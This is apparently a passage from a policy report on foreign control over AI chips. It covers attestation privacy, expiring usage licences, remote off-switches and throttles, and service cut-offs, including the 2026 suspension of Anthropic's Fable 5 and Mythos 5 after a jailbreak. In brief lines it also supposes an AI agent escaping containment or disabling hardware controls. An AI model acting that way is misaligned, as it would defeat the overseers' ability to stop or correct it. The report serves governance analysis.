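| Which chips are at which site | That the 10,000 chips exist and are in use | New chips and spare parts |
| Each chip's firmware version | When each answer arrives | Firmware updates and security patches |
| What the chips are computing | That a check has failed or not arrived | Technical support |
| The individual location measurements | Any change in how often checks fail | A new usage licence, if the chips need one |

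The middle column is less harmless than it looks because the proof would often fail. If each chip responds on 99.9 per cent of days, the chance that all 10,000 respond on the same day is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000, so the daily proof would almost never succeed. The two sides would have to settle for a weaker claim, such as "at least 9,970 chips". About ten chips would fail to respond on a typical day, so that claim would rarely fail by accident, but around 20 chips could be smuggled out unnoticed. A stricter threshold would catch more smuggling but also give the vendor more false alarms to act on.

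Repeated questions are a more serious leak. If the vendor can ask about any group of chips, it can split the 10,000 in half, ask about each half, and keep dividing the half that fails. Fourteen rounds are enough to find a single missing chip. The vendor could locate a site in the same way by redrawing the permitted territory slightly each time. This is why it matters that users control which properties their machines attest, as Sadeghi and Stüble require. A host state should agree only to a fixed question on a fixed schedule.

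### Can anonymity make a threat harder to aim?

There is a serious argument that privacy reduces leverage after all. A vendor that cannot tell one customer's chips from another's would have to cut off every customer to cut off one, which would hurt the vendor far more. The idea goes back to Sadeghi and Stüble's "non-discrimination" requirement, which was meant to stop powerful companies from shutting out particular operating systems.

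Suppose a vendor earns $2 billion a year from the target and $40 billion from all the customers whose chips can't be told apart. Its government wants a concession worth $5 billion. Threatening the target alone is worthwhile because it risks only $2 billion a year. If the government had to threaten every customer, it would put $40 billion at risk for the same concession, and the target would have good reason to doubt the threat.

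This works best for things a vendor distributes to everyone in the same form. If Nvidia published one firmware update for all H100s, and the chips accepted it without contacting Nvidia, an operator in a cut-off country could get the file from a friend elsewhere. Nvidia would have to withhold a security patch from its allies' data centres to keep it from one government. The protection is stronger if the group includes large American customers. The planned campus in Abu Dhabi has a cruder version of this protection, because American cloud companies are to use its computing power and would suffer if someone shut it down.

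But the argument holds only if the vendor has no other way to identify the customer, and it usually has several. New chips have a buyer, a delivery address and often an export licence application. Support contracts name the customer. Ansari describes know-your-customer checks in which a cloud company records who ultimately owns its client and what the client wants the computing power for. All of this is already in *k* in the formula above. Group signatures do not remove it, so they offer no protection against a refusal to sell more chips.

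A government can use location checks to target a country's chips even if the proof hides where in the permitted territory each chip is. If the vendor state removes the UAE from that territory, every chip in the UAE fails the next check, without the vendor having to identify any of them.

Revocation causes a similar problem, because any workable scheme has to exclude stolen keys and unsafe firmware. In Chen and colleagues' protocol, the operator can prove that its firmware is not on a list of revoked versions, and the verifier and operator may negotiate that list. A vendor that knew which version a particular ministry used could insist on adding it. Sadeghi and Stüble ask for both selective revocation and non-discrimination, but the power to revoke selectively can also be used to discriminate. An independent body could control the list, provided the vendor had no other way to exclude machines.

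Anonymity can therefore give a vendor state more reason not to carry out some threats against installed chips, mainly threats to withhold a common update. It does little for a large, publicly known customer such as G42. It also puts the rest of the group at risk, because if a vendor state carried out a threat that it could not target at one country, countries with no part in the dispute would lose service too.

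### When the host state distrusts the vendor's key

All of Nvidia's chip certificates depend on a root key that Nvidia controls. A government that thinks Nvidia might misuse this key has reason to doubt the privacy claim as well. Nvidia could sign firmware that copies data out of protected memory, and the chip would still report that it was running approved firmware.

A hidden message inside the proof would be even harder to detect. Proofs and signatures contain random numbers, and malicious firmware could replace one of them with an encrypted serial number. Only the vendor could read it, and it would look random to everyone else.

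The operator can close much of this gap by preventing the chip from communicating directly with the outside world. In one version that Sadeghi and Stüble sketch, the chip's signature is a secret input to a zero-knowledge proof. The chip gives its signature to the operator's server, which sends out only the proof, using its own random numbers. The host state can write and inspect the server's software, so it no longer has to trust the chip not to send hidden messages. The protocol of Chen and colleagues offers less protection because its output includes the chip's signature and a random number generated by the chip. The older sketch is therefore a better starting point for a government worried about hidden messages.

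This does not help with protected hardware, where the operator's secrets are inside the vendor's device. An open design would help, because engineers from the host state could read it and look for a reporting channel. Ansari notes that OpenTitan and Caliptra, two open-source designs for the part of a chip that holds its keys and checks its firmware, could be the basis for a separate checking processor.

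A host state cannot tell from reading a chip's design whether the factory followed it. Petrie and colleagues want a supply chain that all the parties can monitor. A host state could also take apart randomly chosen chips from each shipment and compare them with the published design, though this destroys expensive hardware and would probably miss a change made to only a few chips. Ansari argues that making tampering impossible is unrealistic, and that the standard should be closer to nuclear inspection, in which tampering leaves evidence.

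Unlike any of the cryptography, a single inspection can address both of the host state's objections, because engineers looking for a hidden reporting channel can also look for a stop command. Their findings would be valid only until the next firmware update.

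## Usage licences that expire

A chip can keep its owner's work completely secret and still stop working if someone abroad refuses to sign a number. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) gives the most detailed plan for such a chip. The authoriser receives random numbers and decides whether to sign them, but never receives the chip's programs, data or results.

### How the off-switch works

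Petrie would spread thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across the chip. Each block controls something simple that the chip cannot do without, such as addition or the routing of data from one part to another. A block works as follows:

1. Request. The block generates a 128-bit random number, and the operator forwards it to the authoriser.
2. Sign. If the authoriser approves, it signs the number with its private key. The result is a licence.
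3. Check. The block tests the signature against a public key built permanently into its circuitry, and confirms that the licence matches the number it generated.
4. Add. If the licence passes, the block adds a set amount to its usage allowance.
5. Count down. Each operation the block performs reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops.

If *q* is the amount each licence adds, *k* the number of valid licences since the chip was last switched on, and *w* the number of operations since then, the allowance is

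*A* = *kq* − *w*.

When the authoriser stops signing licences, *k* stops growing and the chip runs until *w* reaches *kq*. This calculation is the same whatever the operations are for, so the authoriser does not need to know their purpose. An operator cannot reuse an old licence, because a block has a negligible chance of generating the same random number again.

Petrie estimates that each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would take up about 0.5 per cent of an H100, which has 80 billion. Nobody has built the design, so these estimates rest on the published sizes of similar circuits. Ansari classes hardware off-switches as technically plausible but lacking working prototypes. The switches would also have to be built into a future generation of chips, which would take years to design and even longer to replace the chips already in use.

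Petrie chose a dead man's switch, a mechanism that stops a machine unless someone keeps approving its operation, because an "off" signal cannot reliably reach a chip that is in an unknown location, physically shielded and disconnected from the internet. Making "off" the default solves that problem for the authoriser, but it means the host state's chips also stop if the authoriser makes a mistake or loses its connection. If someone destroyed every copy of the authoriser's key, the chips would stop permanently. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places, but the host would have to trust someone else to maintain them.

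### Earlier proposals and chips already sold

The idea of a licence for AI chips is older than this design. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed "operating licences" that the manufacturer or a regulator would renew periodically. It compared them to the product licences that unlock commercial software. A security module on the chip would block it from running without a current licence. CNAS estimated that leading companies could develop the necessary hardware security in 18 months to four years.

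CNAS proposed these licences alongside privacy-preserving verification, as a better approach than secret monitoring or back doors. One suggested use was against chip owners who refuse a legally required check. A host state could therefore lose the use of its chips for refusing a check, even if it was satisfied that the check would reveal nothing sensitive. The module would also block chips with out-of-date firmware, so a government that distrusted an update could not skip it and keep using the chips.

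Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, proposed a version called offline licensing. As Ansari describes it, a chip with an expired licence falls back to 1 per cent of its normal performance. At that speed a 60-day training run would take more than 16 years, which for a national AI programme is little different from a complete stop. The researchers compared their proposal to Intel On Demand, a commercial scheme for enabling processor features through licences. Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial software defined silicon initiative* reports that Intel is discontinuing the scheme, whose public code repository was archived in November 2025. Intel's decision does not affect RAND's technical argument, but it makes the precedent less reassuring to a chip company.

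*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes how to add offline licensing to chips that customers already own. Each licence is a small signed file containing the chip's identity, a licence number and an allowance in clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's work. The paper's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last 5.8 days on a chip running at two billion cycles per second. Petrie thought a robust version might take six months to develop, and that Nvidia's H100 appeared to have the necessary security features.

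A government that bought chips without an off-switch might therefore be asked to add one later through a firmware update. Where a vendor state could not compel the update, Petrie suggests making it a condition of favourable treatment in future export licence applications, or of keeping the warranty. Rollback protection would then prevent the owner from reinstalling the older firmware. The host could refuse the update and its installed chips would keep running, but it would have to weigh keeping them free of foreign control against its access to the next generation of chips.

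### A licence Nvidia already sells

Nvidia has long sold expiring software licences for its virtual-GPU products, which provide graphics processing to virtual desktops and workstations, among other uses. The licences are not generally required for Nvidia's AI chips, but they show how a company handles expiry when it wants to keep its customers.

Nvidia's *Virtual GPU Client Licensing User Guide* describes how a machine gradually loses capability if it cannot obtain a licence. The machine starts at full capability. After 20 minutes without a licence, programs that use CUDA, Nvidia's system for general computing on its GPUs, begin to slow down. After 24 hours, CUDA stops working. A later edition says a licence is normally lent for one day, with settings from 10 minutes to seven days. Full capability returns when the machine obtains a licence, though users may have to restart some programs.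 The guide is part of Nvidia's current documentation, which the company updated in November 2026.

The licence server can run in the customer's own building. According to Nvidia's *Delegated License Service User Guide*, such a server is "fully disconnected" from Nvidia's licensing portal, so the customer downloads licences from the portal and transfers them to the server by hand. Machines on isolated networks can instead read a licence from a local file.

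Under Nvidia's arrangement, a virtual machine may need a new licence every day, but it gets one from a server that the customer controls, without Nvidia having to approve each renewal. Nvidia still controls the supply of licences to that server. A host state could ask for something similar for AI chips, with a stock of permissions held inside its territory. The authoriser would then be unable to stop the chips until the stock ran out, so it would lose the control that export-control officials want from a short licence.

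### Seventy-two hours

Suppose a host state runs 10,000 H100-class chips with Petrie's security blocks, and each chip holds a three-day allowance. If the authoriser refuses all further licences, the cluster stops within 72 hours at its normal rate of work. The host therefore has at most 72 hours' warning, and the authoriser has to wait up to 72 hours for the chips to stop if it discovers that they are doing something dangerous. A larger allowance would give the host more warning but lengthen the authoriser's wait by the same amount.

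The host gets less than 72 hours' warning because it may not learn of the refusal until its next request. If *L* is the length of a full allowance and *d* the time between top-ups, the authoriser may have to wait as long as *L* for the allowance to run out, but the host has only *L* − *d* once a request fails. With daily top-ups, the host has 48 hours. If it waits until the allowance is nearly gone to request more, it has almost no time. Nvidia gives an example in which machines renew 12-hour loans after 15 per cent of the loan period. Applied to a three-day allowance, the same rule would leave the host about 61 hours. More frequent top-ups give the host more warning without lengthening the authoriser's wait, provided that each one replaces only what the chips have used.

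Computation is another measure of the authoriser's loss of control. Ten thousand H100s running at 40 per cent of peak speed perform about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second.

| Length of a full allowance | Computation still possible after the last licence | Fewest renewals in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 3.5 × 10²³ operations | 365 |
| 3 days | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 122 |
| 30 days | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 12 |
| 1 year | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 1 |

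A 30-day allowance would let this cluster carry out about 10²⁵ operations after a refusal, enough to reach the EU's threshold for high-impact models. An authoriser worried about large training runs would want a much shorter allowance. A three-day allowance would limit the cluster to a tenth of that amount, although its operator could still do plenty of harm with a model that had already been trained.

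Three days gives the host enough time to save a training run and move a few urgent services to other computers, if it has any, but very little time to settle a diplomatic dispute, let alone replace 10,000 chips. A year would allow serious negotiations and perhaps some purchases elsewhere, but it would give the authoriser little control over a training run that lasts two months. If smuggling were the only concern, the two sides could agree on a length, since a stolen chip that stops working after a month is still a poor investment. Agreement is much harder if the authoriser wants to stop an operator in an emergency and the host fears coercion.

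Because Petrie counts operations, a "three-day" allowance lasts longer on a chip that does less. The host could run 1,000 of its chips for three days, then the next 1,000, and so on, keeping a tenth of the cluster in service for 30 days. The authoriser would wait ten times as long for the last chip to stop, but the total computation would stay at about 10²⁴ operations. This would work less well under the firmware design, which counts clock cycles, because those pass even when a chip has little to do.

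### A power cut removes the buffer

The host can ration its allowance only while all the chips stay switched on. In Petrie's hardware design, the allowance returns to zero at every power-on, so a ten-minute power cut with 70 hours remaining erases all 70 hours. Stored spare licences would not help, because each block generates a new random number that an old licence will not match. During a dispute, any power failure could cause an immediate shutdown, when the host would otherwise have had three days of warning.

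This would be a serious weakness at a site such as Stargate UAE, which Iran's armed forces have presented as a potential target. An attack that damaged the power supply and the data cables could leave thousands of working chips unable to restart, even if the authoriser wanted to help. Petrie proposes licences lasting days to allow time to restore communications, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as alternatives. The spare days would be no help after a restart, though the alternatives would still work. Batteries and generators would reduce the risk, but the host would be paying for them partly because of how its own chips were designed.

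The firmware design is better for the host here, because Petrie would let a chip store several licences in advance, and switching the chip off would destroy only the remainder of the one in use. Five unused licences of 5.8 days each would provide about a month of protection. But an authoriser could keep the stockpile small by requiring proof that a chip had used its old licences before issuing more.

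An authoriser might have to accept longer licences on existing chips anyway. To prevent reuse, the firmware design could record each licence in permanent memory, but Petrie guesses that only tens or hundreds of bits may be free. If each licence used one bit and a chip had 100 to spare, licences would have to last at least 18 days on average to cover five years. A host state would welcome longer licences, but a later chip design could provide more memory and so allow shorter ones.

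### What the authoriser learns from a request

Licence requests in Petrie's hardware design reveal some information, although the random numbers in them reveal nothing about a chip's programs. An authoriser that knows how many blocks each chip has can count the numbers to work out how many chips are making requests, and it can see when they make them. Each operation reduces the allowance, so a busy cluster needs renewals more often, and *kq* is an upper limit on the work done since the last restart. An operator that renewed only when necessary would reveal roughly how much computation it had used. Many requests at once would suggest that a site had just restarted.

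The operator could hide much of this by asking for the same amount at the same time every day. It would still have to make extra requests after a power failure, and the authoriser might object if a little-used cluster built up a large allowance.

As with attestation proofs, the random numbers could carry hidden messages. Petrie puts the data leaving each chip at about 10 kB and acknowledges that this may worry the owners of isolated data centres. That figure is about right or slightly low for 1,000 blocks, but 10,000 blocks with 128-bit numbers would send 160 kB. Even 10 kB could hold more than 300 encryption keys of 256 bits each. Blind signatures, which let someone sign a number without seeing it, could address this. The operator would scramble each number before sending it and unscramble the signature afterwards, so a message hidden in the number would not reach the authoriser. Petrie's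 preferred signature algorithm is not well suited to blind signing, but the paper allows for others.

An authoriser could refuse permission even with blind signatures, since a block stops without a valid signature. It could even do without requests by publishing one signed message each day, which every chip would accept once. It would then learn nothing about the chips, including how many there were, but could still stop them all by ceasing to publish.

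This extreme version would make it harder to threaten one country alone, just as a shared firmware update would. But the protection is fragile. Petrie recommends different authorisation keys for different batches of chips, to limit the damage if someone steals a key. If a whole batch went to one country, the authoriser could stop publishing licences for that batch without knowing anything about what the chips were doing.

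The licence system could also later become a means of observation. Petrie suggests that future licences might cover only specific models or approved workloads, and that the blocks could keep a tamper-resistant record of the computations they allowed. A host state that accepted the original design because it revealed little would need some assurance that the next generation of chips would not add these functions.

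### Slowing a chip instead of stopping it

A less drastic form of control would reduce a chip's performance for certain kinds of work. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026), by researchers at Princeton, proposes four controls on the chip's memory system to restrain AI systems that behave dangerously without shutting down everything else on the chip. The controls limit how much data the chip can keep close at hand and how quickly it can fetch more.

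The controls are fairly selective. A language model first processes the user's text, then generates an answer one token at a time. In simulations of an A100, an older Nvidia chip, cutting one type of memory to an eighth of its capacity slowed processing by up to 80 per cent but had almost no effect on generation. Making the same memory eight times slower to respond did roughly the reverse. All four controls together need fewer than about 10,000 flip-flops, the circuits that each store a single bit. The simulations only covered running models, so they do not establish how well the controls would slow training.

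A signal from outside the chip could trigger the slowdown. Ma and Forzani would require cryptographic proof that the signal came from a trusted authority, and cite Petrie's design as a way to check this. A foreign authoriser could therefore hold the key to slowing the chip, just as it could for stopping it completely.

A host state would have some reason to prefer the throttle. If it cut performance by 80 per cent on all work, a cluster of 10,000 chips would do about as much as 2,000 at full speed. A government could keep its most important services running while it negotiated, although a 60-day training run would take 300 days. Work that made little use of the affected memory might hardly slow down.

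But a milder sanction is also easier to impose. In a trade dispute, a vendor state might feel much freer to slow another government's computers by a fifth than to shut them down, since a shutdown could cut off services at hospitals or ministries. Slowing could also be difficult to prove. Ma and Forzani keep the controls out of reach of software so that an AI system cannot disable them, and the operator would probably have to infer their use from a drop in speed. Unlike an expiring licence, a throttle triggered by a command would give no warning, because the change takes effect in well under a millisecond.

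Ansari thinks the main objection to remote disablement is political, because whoever holds the authority to disable chips gains leverage that many states will find unacceptable. A throttle would answer part of that objection if the hardware limited how far anyone could slow the chip. If chips were guaranteed to run at no less than 50 per cent of full speed, a host could insure itself by buying twice as many as it needed. With a minimum of 20 per cent it would need five times as many, and with RAND's figure of 1 per cent, a hundred times as many.

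## Ways to stop foreign-held computing without a switch in the chip

Nvidia says its GPUs contain no kill switches. A host state could believe this and still worry about losing the use of its computers, because they also depend on the cloud company that may run the chips, the AI models that run on them, and the supply of updates and parts. A foreign government can interfere with any of these by giving an order to a company under its own law.

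In November 2026, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published *AI Kill Switches*, a survey by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji of the points at which someone could shut down an AI system. These points range from hardware and physical infrastructure to software and communications networks. Each level has "intervention owners", who have the technical control to carry out a shutdown but may not be the technology's developer or owner. Their actions can be narrow or broad. At the infrastructure level, for example, they could disconnect a single chip or an entire data centre.

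CSET's researchers had hazardous incidents in mind, such as an AI agent escaping from a contained environment. A host state could use the same approach to find where it is exposed, by asking who owns each level and which government can give that owner orders. In Abu Dhabi, the Emirati government has authority over the electricity supply, while Washington has at least partial authority over the login system of an American cloud company there.

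The table applies this to a host state whose chips need no usage licence. The first two rows are based on recent cases, and the others are estimates.

| What the foreign party does | What keeps running | When the loss begins |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraws an AI model that it hosts | The host's chips, and any model stored on them | Within hours |
| Orders a cloud or software company to stop serving a customer | Systems that the customer runs itself | Within hours or days |
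| Closes a verification service or revokes certificates | Programs that do not depend on attestation | At the next check |
| Refuses firmware and security updates | Everything already installed | When somebody finds a serious flaw |
| Refuses spare parts | Every chip that has not failed | Gradually, over years |
| Refuses export licences for new chips | All existing chips | Gradually, although expansion plans suffer at once |

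### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The fastest of these routes was used most prominently in June 2026. On 9 June, the American AI company Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models that were the same underlying system. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected organisations for defensive cybersecurity. Amazon researchers then found a jailbreak, a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards.

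*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reconstructs what followed. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the US Treasury secretary about the jailbreak. The next day officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix it or withdraw the models. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5.21 pm, and by 10 pm both models were offline.

The Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report, describes the letter, in which Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models. Anthropic would need a licence to provide them to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States, including its own employees, with criminal and civil penalties for violations. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the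 company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including Americans.

The two sides disagree about most of what led up to the letter. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, officials said the jailbreak gave access to the full hacking abilities of the more powerful model. One source said the company had dismissed the government's first warnings. A White House official told Politico, in remarks repeated by the privacy association IAPP, that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

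A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company never refused to fix anything. The source said its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes, and that the first call included a request to take Fable 5 down but no details. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the weaknesses found with the jailbreak as minor and already known. The company later reported that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same weaknesses. Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, but it named the models, so others could repeat the test.

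The government's legal authority was also in doubt. Export-control experts told Reuters that the regulations do not control remote access, which is how users reach AI models. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". These doubts did not delay the shutdown. Anthropic complied first and argued afterwards, so a foreign customer would have lost the model that evening even if the government lacked the authority.

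*Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that more than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access to Mythos 5 first. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide from 1 July. By then Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. It had also promised officials early access to future models and a significant amount of computing power for government research. The government had gained a good deal in 18 days, although Anthropic presented some of these commitments as a continuation of earlier work.

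The case is evidence against the idea that a host state is safer when its users cannot be distinguished from American ones. Anthropic could not separate the two groups, so everyone lost access. The US government may not have foreseen this, but it kept the controls in place after it knew. Sharing the service with Americans may still have shortened the dispute, since about 80 cybersecurity executives and experts publicly asked Washington to lift the restrictions. But when the government began approving named organisations, it approved American ones first.

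A much narrower cut-off had happened some weeks earlier. According to Herrera and Nolan's source, the US government asked Anthropic to end a global telecommunications company's access to Mythos, and Anthropic quickly did so. Other news reports identified the company as South Korea's SK Telecom, which denied having links with China. Anthropic knew which customer to disconnect, so nobody else lost service.

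CSET's researchers advise officials to look for the least disruptive action that would stop an incident, which requires knowing where the incident comes from and who can intervene. If privacy limits what a provider knows about its users, the provider may have no narrow way to intervene, and in an emergency it may choose a broad one.

Congress has since considered giving officials explicit shutdown powers. James (2026), in *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*, describes a July 2026 bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to slow a model or shut it down completely. The bill applies to models that cost at least $100 million to train and exempts incidents during red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a system. Fines would reach $20 million a day, so a developer that refused to comply for as long as the June controls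 lasted could owe $360 million. The bill covers models, not chips in other countries, but completely shutting down a hosted model would also cut off its foreign users.

### A hosted model and an installed chip

Fable 5 runs on computers that Anthropic or its cloud partners control, and a user in Abu Dhabi has no copy of the model. Anthropic could therefore comply with the letter in less than five hours without touching anything that its customers owned. The same letter to Nvidia would have forced it to stop sales and support, but a cluster that the Emirati government owned and ran itself would have kept running.

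But a host state that owns its chips can still lose access to the AI models it wants to run on them. Stargate UAE's backers promise to connect ministries to the most advanced models, many of which American companies make. On 13 June a ministry could have had 10,000 working chips and no access to the model its staff had used the day before. It would have had to use a weaker model, such as one of Anthropic's older models, which the order did not affect, or an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run. The open-weight model is safer in a long dispute because the ministry can keep its own copy.

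A data centre that an American cloud company runs on Emirati soil falls between these cases. If the US government ordered the company to stop serving local ministries, the company could close their accounts almost as quickly as Anthropic withdrew its models. Emirati police could take control of the building, but they would not have the administrators' passwords, the encryption keys or the software that assigns work to the chips. A government with good engineers and backups elsewhere might be able to wipe the machines and start again, but this would probably take weeks, and customers would have no service in the meantime.

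### Two disputes over Microsoft services

Cut-offs of ordinary office software are a useful comparison because they have affected institutions that owned plenty of working computers. The better known example is the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague. In February 2025 President Trump issued an order that led to sanctions on its chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. Microsoft then cancelled Khan's email address, according to court staff cited in *Trump’s sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal’s work* (Quell, 2025), an Associated Press report. Khan moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

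Microsoft (2025) gave Danish media a different account. It said it had been in contact with the ICC throughout "the process that resulted in the disconnection of its sanctioned official" and had never stopped or suspended its services to the court. Microsoft confirmed that Khan lost access and denied only that the court did. Its wording leaves open who decided to disconnect him. Neither Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, nor the court would discuss the details, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*.

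The question came up again in Britain in February 2026, when Microsoft's Hugh Milward appeared before Parliament's Business and Trade Committee (*UK trade deal with the US, India and EU*, 2026). Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence* reports that the company later apologised to the committee for an inaccuracy in statements about its dealings with the ICC and asked to correct the record. Microsoft maintains that the court decides its own users' access. If so, American sanctions led an institution in the Netherlands to disconnect its own chief prosecutor, which is hardly more reassuring to a host state than if Microsoft had done it.

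The European Union sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner, on 18 July 2025. Microsoft, an American company, suspended its services to Nayara within days. Russia's Rosneft holds 49 per cent of Nayara. According to S&P Global, the refiner has about 8 per cent of India's refining capacity. The dispute affected a whole company, and the EU had authority over neither Nayara nor Microsoft's head office.

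Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) reports that Nayara employees lost access to official email and to company data they needed for daily work. Nayara turned to Rediff, an Indian provider, so that staff could communicate. It also cut production at its refinery, but because it was short of fuel storage and shipowners wanted to end their contracts. Losing Microsoft's services disrupted the company's work, but there is no sign that it stopped the refinery.

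Nayara went to the Delhi High Court and accused Microsoft of acting on a "unilateral interpretation" of the EU sanctions. Microsoft restored its services on 30 July, before the hearing, according to ThePrint. Microsoft confirmed the restoration and said it was in discussions with the EU about "service continuity", but it did not publicly explain why it had first thought the sanctions required it to stop, or what had changed.

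| | International Criminal Court | Nayara Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Who imposed the sanctions | United States | European Union |
| Who lost service | One named official | Employees across the company |
| Microsoft's account | It never suspended services to the court | It restored service and was talking to the EU |
| Immediate substitute | Swiss email | Indian email |

A quick lawsuit seems to have helped Nayara, but the refiner waited much longer in a dispute with SAP, a German business-software company. Business Today's *Nayara Energy gets interim court relief* (2026) says that SAP blocked Nayara's access to technical support in July 2025. On 21 September 2026, about 14 months later, the Delhi High Court ordered SAP's Indian subsidiary to restore software and support. Business Standard's *SAP must restore Nayara Energy services* (2026) reports the judge's preliminary finding that the suspension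 was a breach of contract.

If a vendor has a local subsidiary and a contract under local law, the host state's courts can order the subsidiary to honour the contract. The courts have much less power over engineers abroad if the vendor's home government has forbidden those engineers to help. A vendor that faces both a court order to provide service and a ban from its home government may leave the host country.

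Microsoft has also cut off services to a government customer by its own decision. Smith (2025), in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, told employees that the company had disabled a set of services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry after reviewing allegations in the *Guardian*. Smith stressed that Microsoft, as a company, decides what to offer its customers. A treaty barring the vendor state from ordering shutdowns would not have prevented this one.

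### When the vendor runs the checking service

Attestation is meant to give people a reason to trust a machine, but a vendor that runs the checking service can refuse to check it. If Nvidia closed its attestation service and the two Nvidia services behind it to a country, the chips there would keep computing, and programs that don't use attestation would run as before.

Losing access to attestation would disrupt work wherever someone had made it a requirement. A program already running in Nvidia's encrypted mode could probably continue, but after a restart the operator would have to pass a new check before reloading it. A foreign bank renting the chips might refuse to send more data without proof that they were genuine. An operator that depended on such customers could lose its business within a day, while a ministry that trusted its own machines might skip the check.

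Revoking a certificate has much the same effect on a smaller scale. The chip itself is unchanged, but verifiers reject it because its certificate is now listed as revoked. Nvidia could do this to a single site if it knew the serial numbers of the chips sent there. Each verifier starts rejecting the chip when it next checks the certificate's status. If a verifier keeps an accepted result for 24 hours, it may continue to accept the chip for up to 24 hours after the revocation.

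Intel has already closed a service of this kind, for ordinary commercial reasons. Its Software Guard Extensions (SGX) create protected areas in a processor's memory. The older form of SGX attestation used group signatures to hide which processor had signed a report. The processor encrypted part of the report so that only Intel's online service could check it. Intel set the service's end-of-life date as 2 April 2025. Protected programs could still run after that, but anyone who relied on the service could no longer have new reports from them checked.

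Intel gave long notice and had a replacement ready. With the replacement, a data centre downloads certificates from Intel, stores them and checks reports itself. Developers had to change their software, and some older processors could not use the new system. The old system hid a processor's identity well, but everyone who used it depended on Intel to keep a server running.

Local verification removes most of that daily dependence. Nvidia, too, offers a verifier that customers can run on their own machines, although by default it contacts Nvidia for reference values and certificate status. A host state that wanted to be ready for a cut-off would need to store three things in advance:

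1. Nvidia's public root certificate and the certificates of all its chips, so that it could test signatures.
2. The reference values for the firmware it uses. These would stay correct during a cut-off, because no new firmware would be arriving.
3. A recent list of revoked certificates, which would gradually go out of date.

Suppose the host's verifier accepts a revocation list up to 30 days old. It can then work for 30 days after the last contact with Nvidia, but it may also accept a stolen key for 30 days. An expiring chip licence involves a similar trade-off, but the authoriser sets the limit and the chip enforces it. The host writes the verifier's rule, so it can change 30 days to 300 during a dispute.

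Outsiders such as the foreign bank might not trust a verifier that the host government runs, especially if the government has just relaxed its rules. The bank and the government could agree in advance on an independent verifier with its own stored copies, but chips delivered later would still need certificates from Nvidia.

### Updates, parts and the next generation

Withholding updates does not immediately stop a chip from working. Its firmware still has a valid signature, so secure boot accepts it. Suppliers normally revoke older firmware through a newer update, so an operator that receives no updates should not receive the revocation either. The installed drivers and programs also keep working. Newer AI software may eventually require drivers that the operator cannot get, but the operator can keep using the older software.

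Security is the more urgent problem. If serious flaws come to light at random, on average three times a year, the chance of going four months without one is 37 per cent, and the chance of going a year without one is *e*⁻³, or about 5 per cent. The host's engineers could repair flaws in the open-source part of Nvidia's driver, but not in the firmware, which needs Nvidia's signature. They could disconnect the cluster from outside networks, which would protect it from many attacks but also make it much less useful to ministries in other buildings.

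A shortage of spare parts takes longer to matter. If a fraction *f* of the chips fails each year and the host cannot replace them, the number left after *t* years is

*N*(*t*) = *N*₀ × (1 − *f*)ᵗ.

A cluster of 10,000 chips with a 5 per cent annual failure rate would have about 8,570 working chips after three years and 7,740 after five if none were replaced. At 10 per cent, it would have 7,290 and 5,900. These rates are assumptions, and an operator could slow the decline by running the chips less hard or taking parts from broken servers. It could also buy spares in advance. A stock of 1,000 would keep the full 10,000 in service for about two years at the 5 per cent rate.

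The average does not account for the failure of a network switch or cooling pump, which can put many working chips out of action. A host that has stockpiled only GPUs may run short of much cheaper parts like these. Companies outside the vendor state make some of them. Losing a few hundred chips would have little effect on a service that answers separate questions, since each server can work alone. It would disrupt a large training run more, because thousands of chips have to work together.

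Refusing export licences for new chips leaves existing chips running, but it may still be the threat a host government fears most. If its competitors doubled their computing power each year while its own stayed the same, its computing power relative to theirs would fall to an eighth of its original level in three years. There would also be no shutdown for a court to reverse.

This threat is strongest at the beginning of a building programme, when a government has committed land, power stations and money but has received few chips. The first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE are 4 per cent of the five-gigawatt campus planned around it, so nearly all of the campus depends on later deliveries. The vendor state's leverage should weaken as those chips arrive, then grow again a few years later when the oldest ones need replacing.

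## US chip-tracking proposals and China's objection to the H20

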